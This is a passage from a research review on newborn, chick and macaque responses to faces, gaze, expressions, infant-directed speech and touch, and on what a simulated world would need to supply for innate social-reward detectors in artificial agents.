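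Tests before birth would rule out practice with faces as an explanation. *Fetuses show preference for face-like patterns* (Hedrih, 2025) describes experiments in which researchers projected lights through the wall of the uterus. Fetuses turned their heads and the lenses of their eyes more towards a face-like arrangement of lights than towards an inverted one. This supports an innate preference for the arrangement, but it is somewhat hard to reconcile with the contrast result, in which newborns seemed to need dark spots rather than light ones.

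The preference is also short-lived. *Development of Attention to Faces during the First 3 Years* reports that most studies using still pictures find no preference for faces between one and three months, and that it reappears after about three and a half months. John Morton and Mark Johnson proposed in 1991 that an inborn mechanism, Conspec, directs newborns' eyes to faces until a learned mechanism takes over. If so, a simulated face may need to match the innate pattern only early in an agent's life, much as in the gosling sketch. *Adults' Awareness of Faces Follows Newborns' Looking Preferences* raises another possibility, that the inborn bias lasts for life but competes with newer habits of looking.

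### Eyes that look back

Byrnes's account also needs an innate detector for eye contact. *Eye contact detection in humans from birth* (2002), by Farroni, Gergely Csibra, Francesca Simion and Johnson, reports that babies two to five days old preferred a face with eyes directed at them to one with eyes turned aside. Four-month-olds showed a stronger electrical brain response to direct gaze. In the 2005 paper, Farroni and colleagues add, from unpublished data, that the newborns' preference disappears when the face is upside down.

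Results from still pictures could have a simpler explanation. Averted eyes are asymmetrical, so they may just be a worse match for a pattern of symmetrical blobs. Two later studies used talking faces and measured whether babies came to recognise the person.

Guellai and Streri (2011), in *Cues for Early Social Skills*, showed 24 newborns an 80-second video of a woman talking in the high, sing-song style that adults use with babies. She looked at the camera in one version and to the side in the other. The babies then saw photographs of her and of a stranger in turn. Of the 12 she had seemed to look at, 10 looked longer at her than at the stranger, averaging 41.4 seconds against 27.4. Only 4 of the 12 in the other group did. Both groups had watched the video for about 68 seconds, so a difference in attention doesn't explain the result.

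Newborns might be responding to the lopsided look of averted eyes rather than to gaze itself. To control for this, *Premises of social cognition* (Guellaï, Hausberger and colleagues, 2020) showed 32 newborns, about two days old, a woman looking either at the camera or slightly above it, which left equal amounts of white on the two sides of the iris. Newborns watched for 58.6 of the 75 seconds when her gaze was direct and 33.1 when it was "faraway". Afterwards, 12 of 16 in the direct group looked longer at the familiar woman, compared with 6 of 16 in the other group.

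This design has the opposite weakness, because babies in the faraway group saw much less of the woman's face and so had less chance to learn it. Raising the iris also changes how it sits between the eyelids. The two studies are more convincing together, since each controls for something the other does not. It is still odd that babies in the 2011 study watched a woman looking aside for as long as one looking at them, while babies in the 2020 study soon lost interest in a woman who looked just over their heads.

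Gaze alone may not have been enough. Guellai and Streri describe an earlier experiment in which a woman looked at newborns and silently moved her lips, and the babies did not come to prefer her. A silent simulated face might therefore activate less of the response than a speaking one. These experiments also measured looking and recognition, whereas Byrnes's eye-contact detector is supposed to raise arousal and make a social reward possible. A baby could look longer at direct gaze without either effect.

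Not all newborns show these preferences. Di Giorgio, Rosa-Salva and colleagues (2021), in *Abnormal visual attention to simple social stimuli in 4-month-old infants*, studied infants with an autistic brother or sister, who are more likely than others to develop autism. At 6 to 10 days old, these infants had shown no preference for an upright face pattern or for direct gaze, while a comparison group preferred both. At four months, the siblings preferred direct gaze and the comparison infants preferred neither picture. Among siblings tested at both ages, the average share of looking time spent on direct gaze rose from 47% to 58%, and it rose in all but one infant.

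Di Giorgio and colleagues interpret this as a delay in the innate preference. Two other studies fit that interpretation less well. One used a live experimenter's face and voice and found no difference between such groups at one week. The other found typical attention to eyes at two months, followed by a decline up to six months. The infants had no diagnoses yet, so the averages may combine quite different children. Because the preference may be delayed, the starting date of a coded detector is another setting to choose. A detector that starts late may miss the period when its signal would help learning most.

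### Chicks that have never seen a face

Chicks can walk and see well within hours of hatching, so researchers can test them before they have met another animal. For *Innate face-selectivity in the brain of young domestic chicks* (2024), Kobylkov, Rosa-Salva and colleagues raised chicks in cages without reflective surfaces, and the experimenter wore a black mask. When the chicks were about a week old, the researchers recorded 540 neurons in the caudolateral nidopallium, an area of the bird brain that combines information from several senses and helps sort objects into categories.

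The chicks saw an empty head silhouette in which dots appeared for half a second. In 43 neurons (8%), the response to two eyes above a beak differed from the response to each of six alternatives: the same dots upside down, three dots in a line, both eyes without the beak, the left eye alone, the right eye alone, and the beak alone. Most of these neurons fired more for the face, and a few fired less. Moving the eyes off centre weakened the effect.

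The count alone is limited evidence, because about 20 neurons would have seemed to prefer any given picture by chance, and 39 preferred the beak alone. A better test is whether a computer program can work out from the neurons' activity which picture the chick saw. Using the face-selective neurons, the program identified the face 42% of the time, against 9% for guessing, but the researchers had chosen those neurons because they responded differently to the face. Using all the recorded neurons, it identified the face 24% of the time. Without the face-selective neurons, it could not tell the upright face from the inverted one.

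This is good evidence that a vertebrate brain can pick out a face-like arrangement without having seen a face. The neurons may not be the detector, though. In about a third of them, the longest selective response came only after the picture had disappeared, and the area receives much of its visual input from the bird's counterpart of the superior colliculus. Kobylkov and colleagues suspect that some of the neurons help the chick act on a face that an earlier stage has detected. They did not test photographs or live birds.

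Chicks may also respond to whether two other animals are facing each other. In Zanon, Lemaire and colleagues (2024), *Innate sensitivity to face-to-face biological motion*, 240 chicks went straight from darkness into an arena with a screen at each end. Each screen showed two walking hens made only of moving points of light, facing each other on one screen and back to back on the other. Over 30 minutes, females spent more time near the facing pair, but the effect was small (a fifth of a standard deviation). Males showed no preference, and only 52% of all the chicks chose the facing pair first.

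Zanon and colleagues think the females recognise a social scene. They also mention that chicks tend to line up with a point-light animal's walking direction. A chick that lined up with either of two hens facing each other would move towards the pair, so it might approach them without recognising an interaction. The effect is small and appears in only one sex, so building a test world around it would be rash.

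### A midbrain detector that needs the cortex

Byrnes's best guess is that the human face detector is in the superior colliculus. Yu, Katz and colleagues recorded 222 neurons there in two macaques (*Short-latency preference for faces in the primate superior colliculus*, 2023). Each monkey stared at a central point while pictures appeared to one side. The 150 pictures included 30 each of faces, bodies, hands, fruit or vegetables, and manufactured objects. The researchers had matched the five categories for contrast, size and fineness of detail.

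The neurons began responding more strongly to faces about 40 milliseconds after the picture appeared, while the face areas of the cortex usually take 80 to 100 milliseconds. By 60 milliseconds, about half the neurons distinguished between categories, and almost all of those responded most strongly to faces. A program could then use the neurons' combined activity to tell faces from other things with 80% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

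So far the colliculus looks very much like Byrnes's detector, but its face signal doesn't seem to come directly from the eye. The researchers injected a drug that temporarily silenced the lateral geniculate nucleus, which relays signals from the eye to the visual cortex. The colliculus also receives fibres directly from the eye, so a face signal carried by those fibres should have survived. Instead, the 114 neurons tested in this part of the study almost stopped responding to pictures of any kind. Anatomists know of no connection from the lateral geniculate nucleus to the colliculus in primates, so the signal probably travels through the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process what the eye sees.

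This is hard to reconcile with the idea of a self-contained detector in the brainstem. If each brain's cortex learned its own code for what the eye sees, genes could not specify which signals the colliculus should treat as a face, and the symbol grounding problem would arise again at a much earlier stage of vision.

The first visual area may develop in nearly the same way in everyone, in which case genes might be able to specify how to combine its outputs to detect faces. Yu and colleagues modelled this area as a set of simple filters, each tuned to edges of a particular position, angle and scale. A weighted sum of the filters' outputs separated their faces from their other pictures with about 80% accuracy, close to that of the colliculus's first response. But the researchers found the weights by training on labelled pictures, so the model shows that the early cortex could supply enough information,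 but not whether an animal inherits a way to use it.

The monkeys were also adults, with years of experience seeing faces. Vlad Ayzenberg, a psychologist outside the team, says in The Transmitter's *Newly found circuit through visual cortex powers first look at faces* that repeating the work in newborn monkeys would settle the developmental debate. A newborn's colliculus might use its direct input from the eye and come to depend on the cortex later. *Face detection mechanisms* (2024), a review from the University of Trento, where the chick studies took place, cites evidence against this. In scalp recordings from babies one to four days old, the response to a face-like pattern seemed to come partly from the cortex.

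The colliculus response also fits poorly with the best-documented newborn preference, which is for upright over inverted patterns. In the first 80 milliseconds, the colliculus neurons separated upright from inverted faces with only 59% accuracy. *Face detection mechanisms* reports that neurons in other recordings from the monkey colliculus and pulvinar, a neighbouring visual structure, did not distinguish the two at all. The fast signal Yu and colleagues found may be good for detecting face-like things but explain little of what newborns do.

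In the National Eye Institute's *NIH researchers discover a new face-detecting brain circuit* (2024), released with the study's publication in *Neuron*, senior researcher Richard Krauzlis suggests that the circuit may drive the development of the brain's more advanced face recognition. Byrnes gives his detectors much the same teaching role.

A detector that is right 80% of the time could be good enough for that. Suppose it fires in 80% of encounters with faces and, by mistake, in 20% of encounters with fruit. In the learning rule from the previous section, *p* ends up near the average of *g*, so it settles around 0.8 for faces and 0.2 for fruit, and the agent can still tell them apart. Mistakes that always involve the same object do more harm. If one kind of rock sets off the detector every time, *p* for that rock climbs towards 1 and the agent learns to treat it as a companion. A simulated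 world usually contains only a few kinds of object, so a programmer can test the detector on each one before training begins.

The same laboratory has since studied facial expressions. Yu, Katz and Krauzlis (2026), in *Processing of facial expressions in primate superior colliculus neurons*, report that after about 50 milliseconds, 10–15% of the neurons responded differently depending on a face's expression, and most of these responded best to threat or fear. Byrnes doubts that particular expressions trigger innate reactions. This result gives some reason to reconsider that doubt, although it doesn't show that the monkeys were born with the response.

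### Why do babies look at faces?

Knowing which pictures work doesn't explain why they work, and a simulated world may need quite different things depending on the reason. *Social Origins of Cortical Face Areas* (Powell, Kosakowski and Saxe, 2018) gives three explanations for how the cortex develops areas devoted to faces, and each also suggests a reason why infants look at faces.

**An innate template.** On this view, a rough map of a face somewhere below the cortex directs the newborn's attention to anything that matches. The idea is modeled on imprinting in chicks, in which a crude template of a hen steers attention, much as in the gosling sketch. The template explains why babies prefer faces within hours of birth, and the strongest evidence for it comes from chicks that had never seen a face. Powell and colleagues noted in 2018 that direct neural evidence in primates was missing, and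 recordings from adult macaques only partly fill that gap. In a published reply to Powell and colleagues, the Harvard neurobiologist Margaret Livingstone accepted that structures below the cortex drive early looking at faces but rejected the idea of a face template.

If there is a template, a simulated agent needs to see three dark blobs in the right arrangement whenever it looks at another agent's face. A still drawing of the face should be enough.

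**General biases for simple shapes.** Newborns might instead prefer visual features that faces happen to have, such as curved outlines or more detail in the upper half. Two results already described count against a top-heavy preference. Babies did not prefer the reversed heads, though these were exactly as top-heavy as the normal ones, and the chick neurons distinguished a face from a top-heavy line of dots. *Face detection mechanisms* concludes that a sensory explanation would need many filters working together. Such a set of filters would be hard to distinguish from a template. Farroni and colleagues similarly argue that a bias which reliably finds faces in a baby's normal surroundings does the same job as one designed for faces.

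The explanation for the face areas of the cortex relies on experience. Parents hold babies in front of them, so faces keep landing on the centre of the retina at a similar distance. Neurons that respond most strongly to curved shapes and central vision are repeatedly active together, and slowly specialise in faces. This explanation uses only known mechanisms, but it can't be complete, because the "face areas" of people born without eyes respond to laughter, chewing and whistling.

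A world built on this explanation could use almost any rounded, top-heavy object as a face. It would require more of the agent's eye, which would need a centre that differs from its edges, and of the caregivers, which would have to keep placing themselves in front of the agent.

**Reward from an answering partner.** Powell and colleagues propose that infants also look at faces because faces respond to what the infants have just done, a property called contingency. When a responsive adult suddenly goes still and blank, babies look away and seem less happy. They also lose interest in a moving, talking face when a live video link switches to a recording of the same person. In one experiment, people raised infant macaques with equal amounts of handling but different amounts of mutual gaze and lip-smacking, a friendly gesture among macaques. The infants that received more gaze and lip-smacking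 later showed more interest in others.

Powell and colleagues suggest that the medial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, registers the value of such exchanges and guides the face areas as they develop. In infants it responds most strongly to signs of friendly attention, such as a smile with direct gaze or an adult who follows the infant's own glance. An early role seemed doubtful because most of this evidence came from babies of four months or older and the region's connections mature slowly. More recent brain imaging makes an early role more plausible. Saxe and Kosakowski (2025), in *Infant Neuroimaging and the Origins of Face Responses in Human Cortex*, find that studies of awake infants do not support a slow sequence of development from the back of the brain to the front.

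The proposal predicts that if an infant's partners always appeared with some other display that responded to its actions, the areas that normally specialise in faces could specialise in that display instead. Still photographs of faces paired with juice should produce abnormal face areas, because the photographs never respond to the infant. The 2018 paper doesn't describe any experiment that tested either prediction.

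Under this explanation, a simulated partner could look like almost anything, provided it responded to the agent's actions at the right time. A well-rendered character that smiled on a fixed schedule would fail, as the recorded video did.

The evidence favours something like a template in the first days after birth and a growing role for contingency in the following weeks, so an experimenter can draw on both explanations. Contingency can't account for a preference in the first hours, and Powell and colleagues accept that a template probably drives it. However, this does little to explain why a baby turns away from a face that still fits the template but has stopped responding. A test world that included only the blobs might start a preference for faces and then fail to sustain it.

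### The least a simulator has to draw

The table lists the simplest stimulus that produced each response in these studies. An even simpler one might work, since researchers have tried only a few alternatives.

| Response | Simplest stimulus | What weakens or removes the response |
|---|---|---|
| Newborns look longer at a face pattern | Three dark squares, two above one, on a light head shape | Turning the pattern over; swapping dark and light |
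| Newborns look longer at direct gaze | A still, upright face with its eyes towards the baby | Eyes turned aside; an upside-down face |
| Newborns recognise someone they have just seen | About 75 seconds of a talking face that looks at them | A gaze to the side or just above the baby; silence |
| Infants a few weeks or months old keep looking at a face | A face that moves and answers them | A blank, still face; a recording |
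| Neurons fire in face-naive chicks | Three dark dots in a head silhouette, for half a second | Turning the dots over; lining them up; removing any; moving the eyes off centre |
| Female chicks stay nearby (weak evidence) | Two point-light hens walking face to face | The same hens back to back |
| Colliculus neurons fire early in macaques | Three dark blobs on a bright oval | Silencing the relay to the visual cortex (tested with photographs) |

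The last row combines Yu and colleagues' work with *Neuronal responses to face-like and facial stimuli in the monkey superior colliculus* (2014). In that study, 216 of 605 neurons responded to the pictures, and they responded fastest to the three-blob patterns, ahead of photographs and line drawings of faces. Blurring the pictures made no difference.

A face detector needs very little detail. In the newborn experiments, each blob was about a seventh as wide as the head, so a renderer can reproduce the stimulus by placing three dark patches of that size on a lighter shape. It also has to keep the patches dark under the world's lighting and show them only when the head is turned towards the observer.

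Detecting gaze direction takes a sharper image than detecting a face. In the 2020 study, the image of the woman filled about 41 by 36 degrees of the baby's view, and each eye about 3 by 6 degrees. Only a small movement of the iris within those 3 degrees distinguished looking at the baby from looking over its head. A simulated face with just enough detail to turn on the conspecific flag could easily have eyes too coarse to show where they are pointing. Agents would then detect each other but could not tell when another agent was looking at them.

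## What do facial expression, tone of voice and touch add?

A baby can detect from a face-like pattern that somebody is there, and can tell from a clear view of the eyes whether that person is looking. But the baby can't tell from these cues alone whether the person is pleased, frightened or angry. In Byrnes's compassion/spite circuit, that information is *V*, the pleasure or displeasure the other person seems to feel, and when *V* is zero, so is the social reward.

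People show their feelings through their faces, voices and touch. If babies respond to one of these signals before any learning, a programmer has to write the response into the agent. If babies learn the response instead, the simulated world only has to contain the signal and pair it reliably with something that matters to the agent.

### Expressions in the first days

*The perception of facial expressions in newborns* (Farroni, 2007) describes three experiments with newborns a few days old. The babies looked longer at a happy face than at a fearful one, but there was no evidence that they could tell a fearful face from a neutral one. Farroni suggests the babies may have learned the preference in their first days of life, which is plausible given how much new parents smile.

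The babies who saw the photographs may simply have liked the white teeth that a broad smile shows. Addabbo, Longhi and colleagues (2018) tried to rule this out in *Dynamic facial expressions of emotions are discriminated at birth*, using short videos in which a woman's neutral face turned happy or disgusted. Both expressions narrowed the eyes and opened the mouth, so no single feature distinguished them. Eighteen two-day-olds who saw the two videos side by side showed no reliable preference. Another 18 watched one expression until they lost interest and then saw it next to the other. They looked at the new expression for 30.7 seconds on average and at the familiar one for 22.8, and 13 of the 18 looked longer at the new one.

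So newborns can distinguish at least one pair of expressions, but this doesn't show that they react to them as good or bad. A baby could notice that two faces move differently without feeling differently about them, and the first group's lack of a preference suggests that this is what happened. Neither experiment included upside-down faces, which might have shown whether the babies saw expressions or just two kinds of movement.

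Infants' preferences also change with age. According to *Are 6-month-old human infants able to transfer emotional information (happy or angry)*, the preference for happy faces generally lasts until about five months and then declines. At three and a half months it extends only to women's faces, which fits the idea that babies learn it from mostly female caregivers. By about seven months, a fearful face holds their attention longer than a happy one. Wide eyes on a neutral face don't have this effect, and neither does an unfamiliar grimace. Few babies have seen many frightened adults by that age, so this bias may be innate but mature late. It counts a little against Byrnes's doubt that particular expressions trigger reactions of their own, though researchers measured attention, not fear or sympathy.

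### A mother's face at the edge of a drop

Towards the end of their first year, infants begin to use other people's emotional reactions to decide what to do in uncertain situations, which psychologists call social referencing. The best-known demonstration uses the visual cliff, a platform with safety glass over a visible drop. James Sorce and colleagues placed 12-month-old crawlers at the edge of a 30 cm drop while their mothers, on the far side, held a happy or a fearful expression without speaking or gesturing. Of the infants who saw a happy face, 74% crossed, while none of the 17 who saw a fearful face did.

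Those numbers make the infants' behaviour look more clear-cut than it was. Karasik, Tamis-LeMonda and Adolph (2016), in *Decisions at the Brink*, point out that 11 of the 17 infants in the fear group had already gone over the brink before they turned back, and would have fallen without the glass. Most infants never looked at their mothers before crossing. About 40% dropped out of the experiment, perhaps because a frozen face upset them. The drop was not really ambiguous either, because 12-month-old crawlers can manage real drops of 6 to 23 cm, depending on the child, and avoid one of 30 cm.

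Experiments with adjustable slopes are more informative, because the researchers first found the steepest slope each infant could manage. Eighteen-month-olds followed their mothers' advice only near that limit. They walked down gentle slopes even when their mothers discouraged them, and refused steep ones even when their mothers coaxed them. When the experimenters dressed them in slippery Teflon-soled shoes, gentle slopes became uncertain too, and the infants started to take advice about those. A version of the visual cliff with a drop of only a few centimetres gave a similar result. I-LABS's *Visual Cliff Experiment*, a teaching page from an infant-research institute at the University of Washington, reports that nearly 75% of infants at the shallow drop did not look at the caregiver, and that those who saw a fearful face crossed anyway.

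The mothers in the slope studies could use words, tone of voice and gestures as well as their faces, so the studies don't isolate the effect of facial expression. They do show that a signal of feeling matters when the infant can't judge the danger alone. In a gridworld where every agent receives a complete map with the hazards marked, a partner's fear adds no information about the hazards. If an experimenter gave these agents expressive faces, the agents might ignore them, and the experimenter might wrongly blame the faces or the circuit.

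Using such advice well also takes experience. Twelve-month-olds who had just begun to walk stepped over the edge of a 50-degree slope, too steep for them to walk down, on 75% of trials when their mothers encouraged them and on more than half when their mothers told them not to. *Emotional Movement Kinematics Guide Twelve‐Month‐Olds’ Visual, but Not Manual, Exploration* summarises research in which 12-month-olds avoided a toy after watching a filmed adult react badly to it, but 10-month-olds did not. These findings can be explained without an innate response to a fearful face. A programmer could reasonably leave the agent to learn social referencing, as long as agents' expressions reflect what happens to them.

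### When a partner goes still

Edward Tronick and colleagues introduced the still-face procedure in 1978. An adult plays with an infant for a few minutes, stops and stares at the infant with a blank expression, then resumes playing. During the blank phase, infants typically look away, smile less and fuss more. *Pre-linguistic infants employ complex communicative loops to engage mothers in social exchanges* reports that infants from about three months also vocalise more while the mother is still, apparently to get her to interact again.

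The adult's expression, voice and responsiveness all disappear at once, so the procedure can't show which loss the infant is reacting to. Babies lose interest when a live video link switches to a recording, which still has the moving face and the voice. This suggests that much of the reaction is to the loss of responsiveness.

It is not settled whether newborns react this way. In *Neonates’ responses to repeated exposure to a still face*, Nagy, Pilling and colleagues (2017) ran the procedure twice with 84 babies, the youngest two hours old. In the first round, average eye contact fell from 16.9 seconds in three minutes of play to 12.7 seconds in three minutes of still face, and crying rose from 0.4 seconds to 6.7. Crying became even more frequent after the adult started playing again. An earlier experiment by Nagy is evidence against tiredness as the cause, because newborns who received the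 same amount of attention without interruption showed no such changes. But two other research groups found no still-face effect in newborns. One of them saw it at one month in babies whose mothers gave them extra skin-to-skin contact, and only at three months in the rest. If that difference is real, touch may help prepare babies to respond to faces.

Experience with face-to-face play doesn't explain the effect in any simple way. *Universality without uniformity* (Wefers, Schuhmacher and colleagues, 2022) compared three-month-olds in the German city of Münster with three-month-olds in Kichwa communities in rural Ecuador, where babies spend more time in contact with a parent's body, often wrapped on the mother's back. When a smiling stranger went still, the share of time infants spent looking at the stranger fell from 56% to 38% in Münster and from 69% to 24% among the Kichwa infants, although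 the researchers had expected the German infants to react more strongly. At four and a half months the two groups no longer differed reliably.

To reproduce the still-face experiment in a simulation, a programmer would need a partner that can respond to the agent and then stop. If the agents never respond to one another, every partner is unresponsive from the start, and the agent has no earlier responses to miss.

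### The melody of speech

The vocal folds open and close at a rate that listeners hear as pitch, very roughly 200 times a second (200 hertz) in women and 120 in men. The pitch contour is the curve this rate traces over an utterance. Its range is the distance between the lowest and highest points, which researchers often measure in semitones, the steps between neighbouring keys on a piano:

range = 12 × log₂(highest pitch ÷ lowest pitch)

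A voice that rises from 200 to 400 hertz covers 12 semitones, and so does a deeper voice that rises from 120 to 240 hertz. Tempo is how fast syllables follow one another.

Adults in many cultures change their facial expression, tone of voice and touch when they talk to babies. They speak more slowly, vary their pitch more and exaggerate their vowels. Babies prefer this infant-directed speech to speech between adults, even when it is in a foreign language or when experimenters have filtered a recording to leave only the prosody.

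*Evidence for Infant-directed Speech Preference Is Consistent Across Large-scale, Multi-site Replication* (Zettersten, Cox and colleagues, 2024) compared two sources of evidence on how strongly infants prefer infant-directed speech to adult-directed speech. The first was a meta-analysis, which pooled 112 estimates from 30 papers. The second was a single experiment that many laboratories ran in the same way on infants aged 3 to 15 months, yielding 102 estimates from 62 laboratories. The effect size is the difference in average looking time between the two kinds of speech, divided by the standard deviation.

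| | Meta-analysis | Multi-site replication |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect size | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.22 to 0.47 | 0.27 to 0.42 |
| Change per month of age | none detectable | +0.04 |
| Estimate if journals favour positive results as much as is typical in the field | 0.17 | not applicable |

An effect of 0.35 is moderate, and a researcher would need at least 66 infants for an 80% chance of detecting it. An earlier version of the meta-analysis estimated the effect at 0.67, before other researchers corrected errors and added studies. The replication is more trustworthy than the meta-analysis because it included every laboratory's result, whatever the outcome.

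The studies agree about the size of the preference, but their disagreement about age matters more here. If the preference grows by 0.04 standard deviations a month, it grows by about half a standard deviation in a year, and learning is the obvious explanation. Zettersten and colleagues suggest that infants come to associate this way of speaking with being addressed, which would make it similar to eye contact. But all the laboratories in the replication played the same recordings, which may have suited older infants better. In the separate studies, researchers could choose material to suit the age they were testing, which could have hidden any growth.

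Other researchers have reported the preference in two-day-olds. But even these infants have experience with voices, because fetuses can hear the rise and fall of their mothers' voices for weeks before birth. Human research on voices therefore has no equivalent of studies using chicks raised in the dark, which have no visual experience before testing.

Infants also respond to what the melody expresses. For *Approval and Disapproval*, Anne Fernald (1993) played recordings of approving and forbidding speech to 120 five-month-olds. Approvals spoken to infants tend to be long and smooth, with pitch that rises and falls over a wide range, while prohibitions are short, low and abrupt. The infants smiled more at approvals and showed displeasure more often at prohibitions. This happened with English, nonsense English, German and Italian, but not with Japanese, possibly because Japanese mothers use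 a narrower pitch range. The differences were small, and they disappeared when the recordings were of adults talking to adults.

The infants responded to speech in foreign languages, so they weren't relying on words. The response may still be learned, since five months is long enough to notice that one kind of melody comes with smiles and another with having something taken away. Either way, a simulated voice could convey approval without speech. A tone with the right contour might be enough, provided its pitch varied as widely as a parent's does.

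### Stroking at the right speed

Skin has two systems for sensing touch. Fast nerve fibres carry signals about what is touching the body and where, at tens of metres a second. C-tactile fibres lack the fatty sheath that speeds up the others, so their signals travel at about one metre a second. A signal from the hand takes most of a second to reach the brain, which is too slow to guide quick movements such as catching a ball.

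Line Löken and colleagues (2009) recorded from both kinds of fibre in people's arms while a soft brush moved across the skin. The fast fibres fired more as the brush moved faster. The C-tactile fibres fired most between 1 and 10 cm a second, the same speeds that people rated as most pleasant. Rochelle Ackerley and colleagues (2014) later found that these fibres respond best when the brush is about as warm as skin, which, together with their response to speed, makes them fairly good detectors of a caress.

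A programmer could approximate the preference for speed with a curve such as

response = exp(−½ × (ln(*v* ÷ 3))²)

where *v* is the stroking speed in centimetres a second. The response is 1 at 3 cm a second, about 0.5 at 1 or 10, and 0.07 at 0.3 or 30. The formula is only an illustration, but it makes clear what the world has to supply. A gridworld in which two agents can be in neighbouring cells has contact of a sort, and no speed. Its agents could not tell a stroke from a collision.

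Merle Fairhurst and colleagues (2014) brushed the arms of nine-month-olds at 0.3, 3 and 30 cm a second. The infants' heart rates slowed only at the middle speed, a sign that it calmed them or caught their interest. Brain scans by Jetro Tuulari and colleagues (2019) found that gentle stroking activates the posterior insula, a region involved in feelings from the body, in babies 11 to 36 days old. The case for an innate trigger is stronger for touch than for expression or voice, because the nerve fibres in the skin are themselves tuned to stroking speed, and this tuning doesn't depend on the brain learning anything. It is harder to establish whether babies enjoy the signal from the start.

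Wefers and colleagues also tested what happens when touch stops. The stranger kept a neutral face and looked past the infant throughout, so that expression and eye contact played no part. She moved the infant's hands and feet, held the infant in her arms, then put the infant back in the seat and did nothing. In both countries, infants showed signs of distress about 5% of the time at first and more than 20% afterwards. Only the Kichwa infants also smiled less and looked at her less. This fits an innate dislike of losing contact, with habits of care shaping the other responses. The evidence is imperfect, because the stranger also stopped talking when she stopped touching, and there was no comparison group of infants who continued to be held.

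Touch can carry a warning as well as comfort. In *Emotion Regulation Via Maternal Touch* (Hertenstein and Campos, 2001), mothers held their 12-month-olds while new objects appeared. Some mothers tightened their fingers around the infant's abdomen and drew in a sharp breath, some relaxed their grip, and some did neither. Infants whose mothers tightened their grip touched the objects less and seemed more upset. They may have been reacting partly to the sound of the breath. But if the grip contributed, a simulated skin would have to register pressure and how suddenly it changes, as well as stroking speed.

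### Does a voice guide infants more than a face?

In *Is visual reference necessary?*, Vaish and Striano (2004) had mothers use a happy face alone, a happy voice alone, or both to encourage their 12-month-olds to cross a visual cliff. The infants crossed faster with the voice alone or with both than with the face alone. They looked at their mothers less with the voice alone than with both, so the voice worked without their having to check the face.

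The mothers gave only encouragement, and a fearful face might do better against a fearful voice, but other results point the same way. In tests, infants notice a change of emotion at about four months when a face and voice are presented together, at five with a voice alone and at seven with a silent face. (The newborns who distinguished happy from disgusted faces had an easier task, because they saw a single woman's face repeated until they were bored with it.) Combining face and voice also helps infants work out what an emotion is about. In *The role of intersensory redundancy in the emergence of social referencing* (2012), infants of five and a half months saw a woman react with delight to one toy and displeasure to another. Only those who could also hear her noticed when the pairing of toy and emotion changed.

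One reason may be that an infant looking at the drop can hear a voice but must turn to see a face. If simulated agents see only a narrow cone in front of them, a designer who gives them expressive faces but no sound should expect them to miss most of the expressions.

### Two weak cues and a hen

A model of inexperienced animals gives a designer short of computing power a reason to hesitate before treating the channels as alternatives and simulating only the best one. Newly hatched chicks have several unlearned preferences. *When shapes are more than shapes* lists preferences for face-like patterns, the motion of living things, and simple shapes that start moving by themselves or change speed. Most of these preferences are weak and soon fade, which is puzzling if they evolved to keep chicks close to their mothers.

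*Multiple weak biases support adaptive choices without prior experience* (Versace and de Bivort, 2026) argues that weak attractions are useful. A chick with an overwhelming attraction to red would follow anything red. Several mild attractions pull it strongly only when they coincide, and few things other than a hen are red, face-like and moving upwards at once. Queen Mary University of London's announcement, *Unsupervised strategies for naive animals* (2026), gives an example that combines sight and hearing, a face-like pattern together with clucking. Versace and de Bivort's model also predicts that evolution will favour cues that are common in the target and rare in the background.

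The arithmetic behind this is short. Suppose a chick has 1,000 encounters, 50 of them with its mother and 950 with other things, so the odds that any given encounter is with the mother are 1 to 19. A face-like pattern is visible in 80% of encounters with her and, by accident, in 10% of the others. Clucking has the same frequencies. These numbers are invented. The rule for updating the odds is

new odds = old odds × (frequency of the cue with the mother ÷ frequency without her)

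Each cue multiplies the odds by 0.8 ÷ 0.1 = 8. One cue raises the odds to 8 to 19, a probability of 30%, so the chick would still be wrong more often than right. If the cues occur independently, a second cue raises the odds to 64 to 19, a probability of 77%.

| The chick approaches if there is | Approaches to the mother (of 50) | Approaches to other things (of 950) | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
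| a face-like pattern | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| clucking | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| either | 48 | 180.5 | 21% |
| both | 32 | 9.5 | 77% |

If the chick requires both cues, it makes 32 correct approaches instead of the 40 it would have made requiring only one, but a tenth as many mistakes. A real chick would presumably be less rigid, for example by drifting slowly towards one cue and hurrying towards two.

Byrnes's conspecific flag works more like the third row, since a face or a voice can turn it on alone. That may be good enough for a signal that trains a predictor, because the predictor can average out some errors. But if human detectors add up weak cues, a test world with a single channel may never activate them properly. Suppose each cue contributes 0.6 and the circuit fires at 1. In a silent world the total never passes 0.6, and the instinct stays off however well the programmer draws the faces.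 The newborns' failure to recognise a woman after watching her lips move in silence is consistent with this. However, the chick neurons that fired at three dots in a silhouette show that one cue can have some effect by itself. Versace and de Bivort offer their model as a source of testable predictions, and nobody has yet shown that babies combine a face and a voice in this way.

The programmer could lower the threshold to 0.6 so that a face alone is enough. In a sparse simulated world this would seem to work perfectly, because nothing but an agent looks like a face. In the chick's world, clucking alone would then be enough too, and the same setting gives the results in the "either" row of the table, about 180 mistakes for 48 successes.

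Keeping the threshold at 1 and adding sound to the simulated world may not work either, because the second multiplication by 8 is valid only if the cues are independent among things other than the mother. If 38 of the 95 misleading faces belonged to other birds that also cluck, both cues together would pick out the mother 32 times and something else 38 times, and the share of correct picks would drop from 77% to 46%. If every simulated agent has a face and a voice and no object has either, the voice adds no information beyond the face. To test a circuit that combines cues, the world also needs some silent face-like things and some voices that don't come from any agent.

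## What happens when a child or animal grows up without one of these channels?

Children and animals that grow up without one of these channels provide the closest natural test of a world where it is missing. Some children are born blind or deaf, or with a face that can't move, and a few researchers have raised animals that never saw a face. If an instinct needs a particular channel, it should fail in individuals who grew up without that channel. Most of them had plenty of other signals, which is the main difficulty in applying their cases to a simulated world.

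### Three macaques and a welder's mask

*Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation* (Arcaro, Schade and colleagues, 2017) describes three macaques that laboratory staff in welders' masks raised by hand. The monkeys lived in a curtained-off part of a larger monkey room, where they could hear and smell other monkeys but not see them. Staff handled and played with them several times a day. Each had a fur-covered surrogate that hung from the cage and moved when the monkey did. The monkeys therefore had touch, voices and responsive partners, and lacked only faces, except during brief test sessions.

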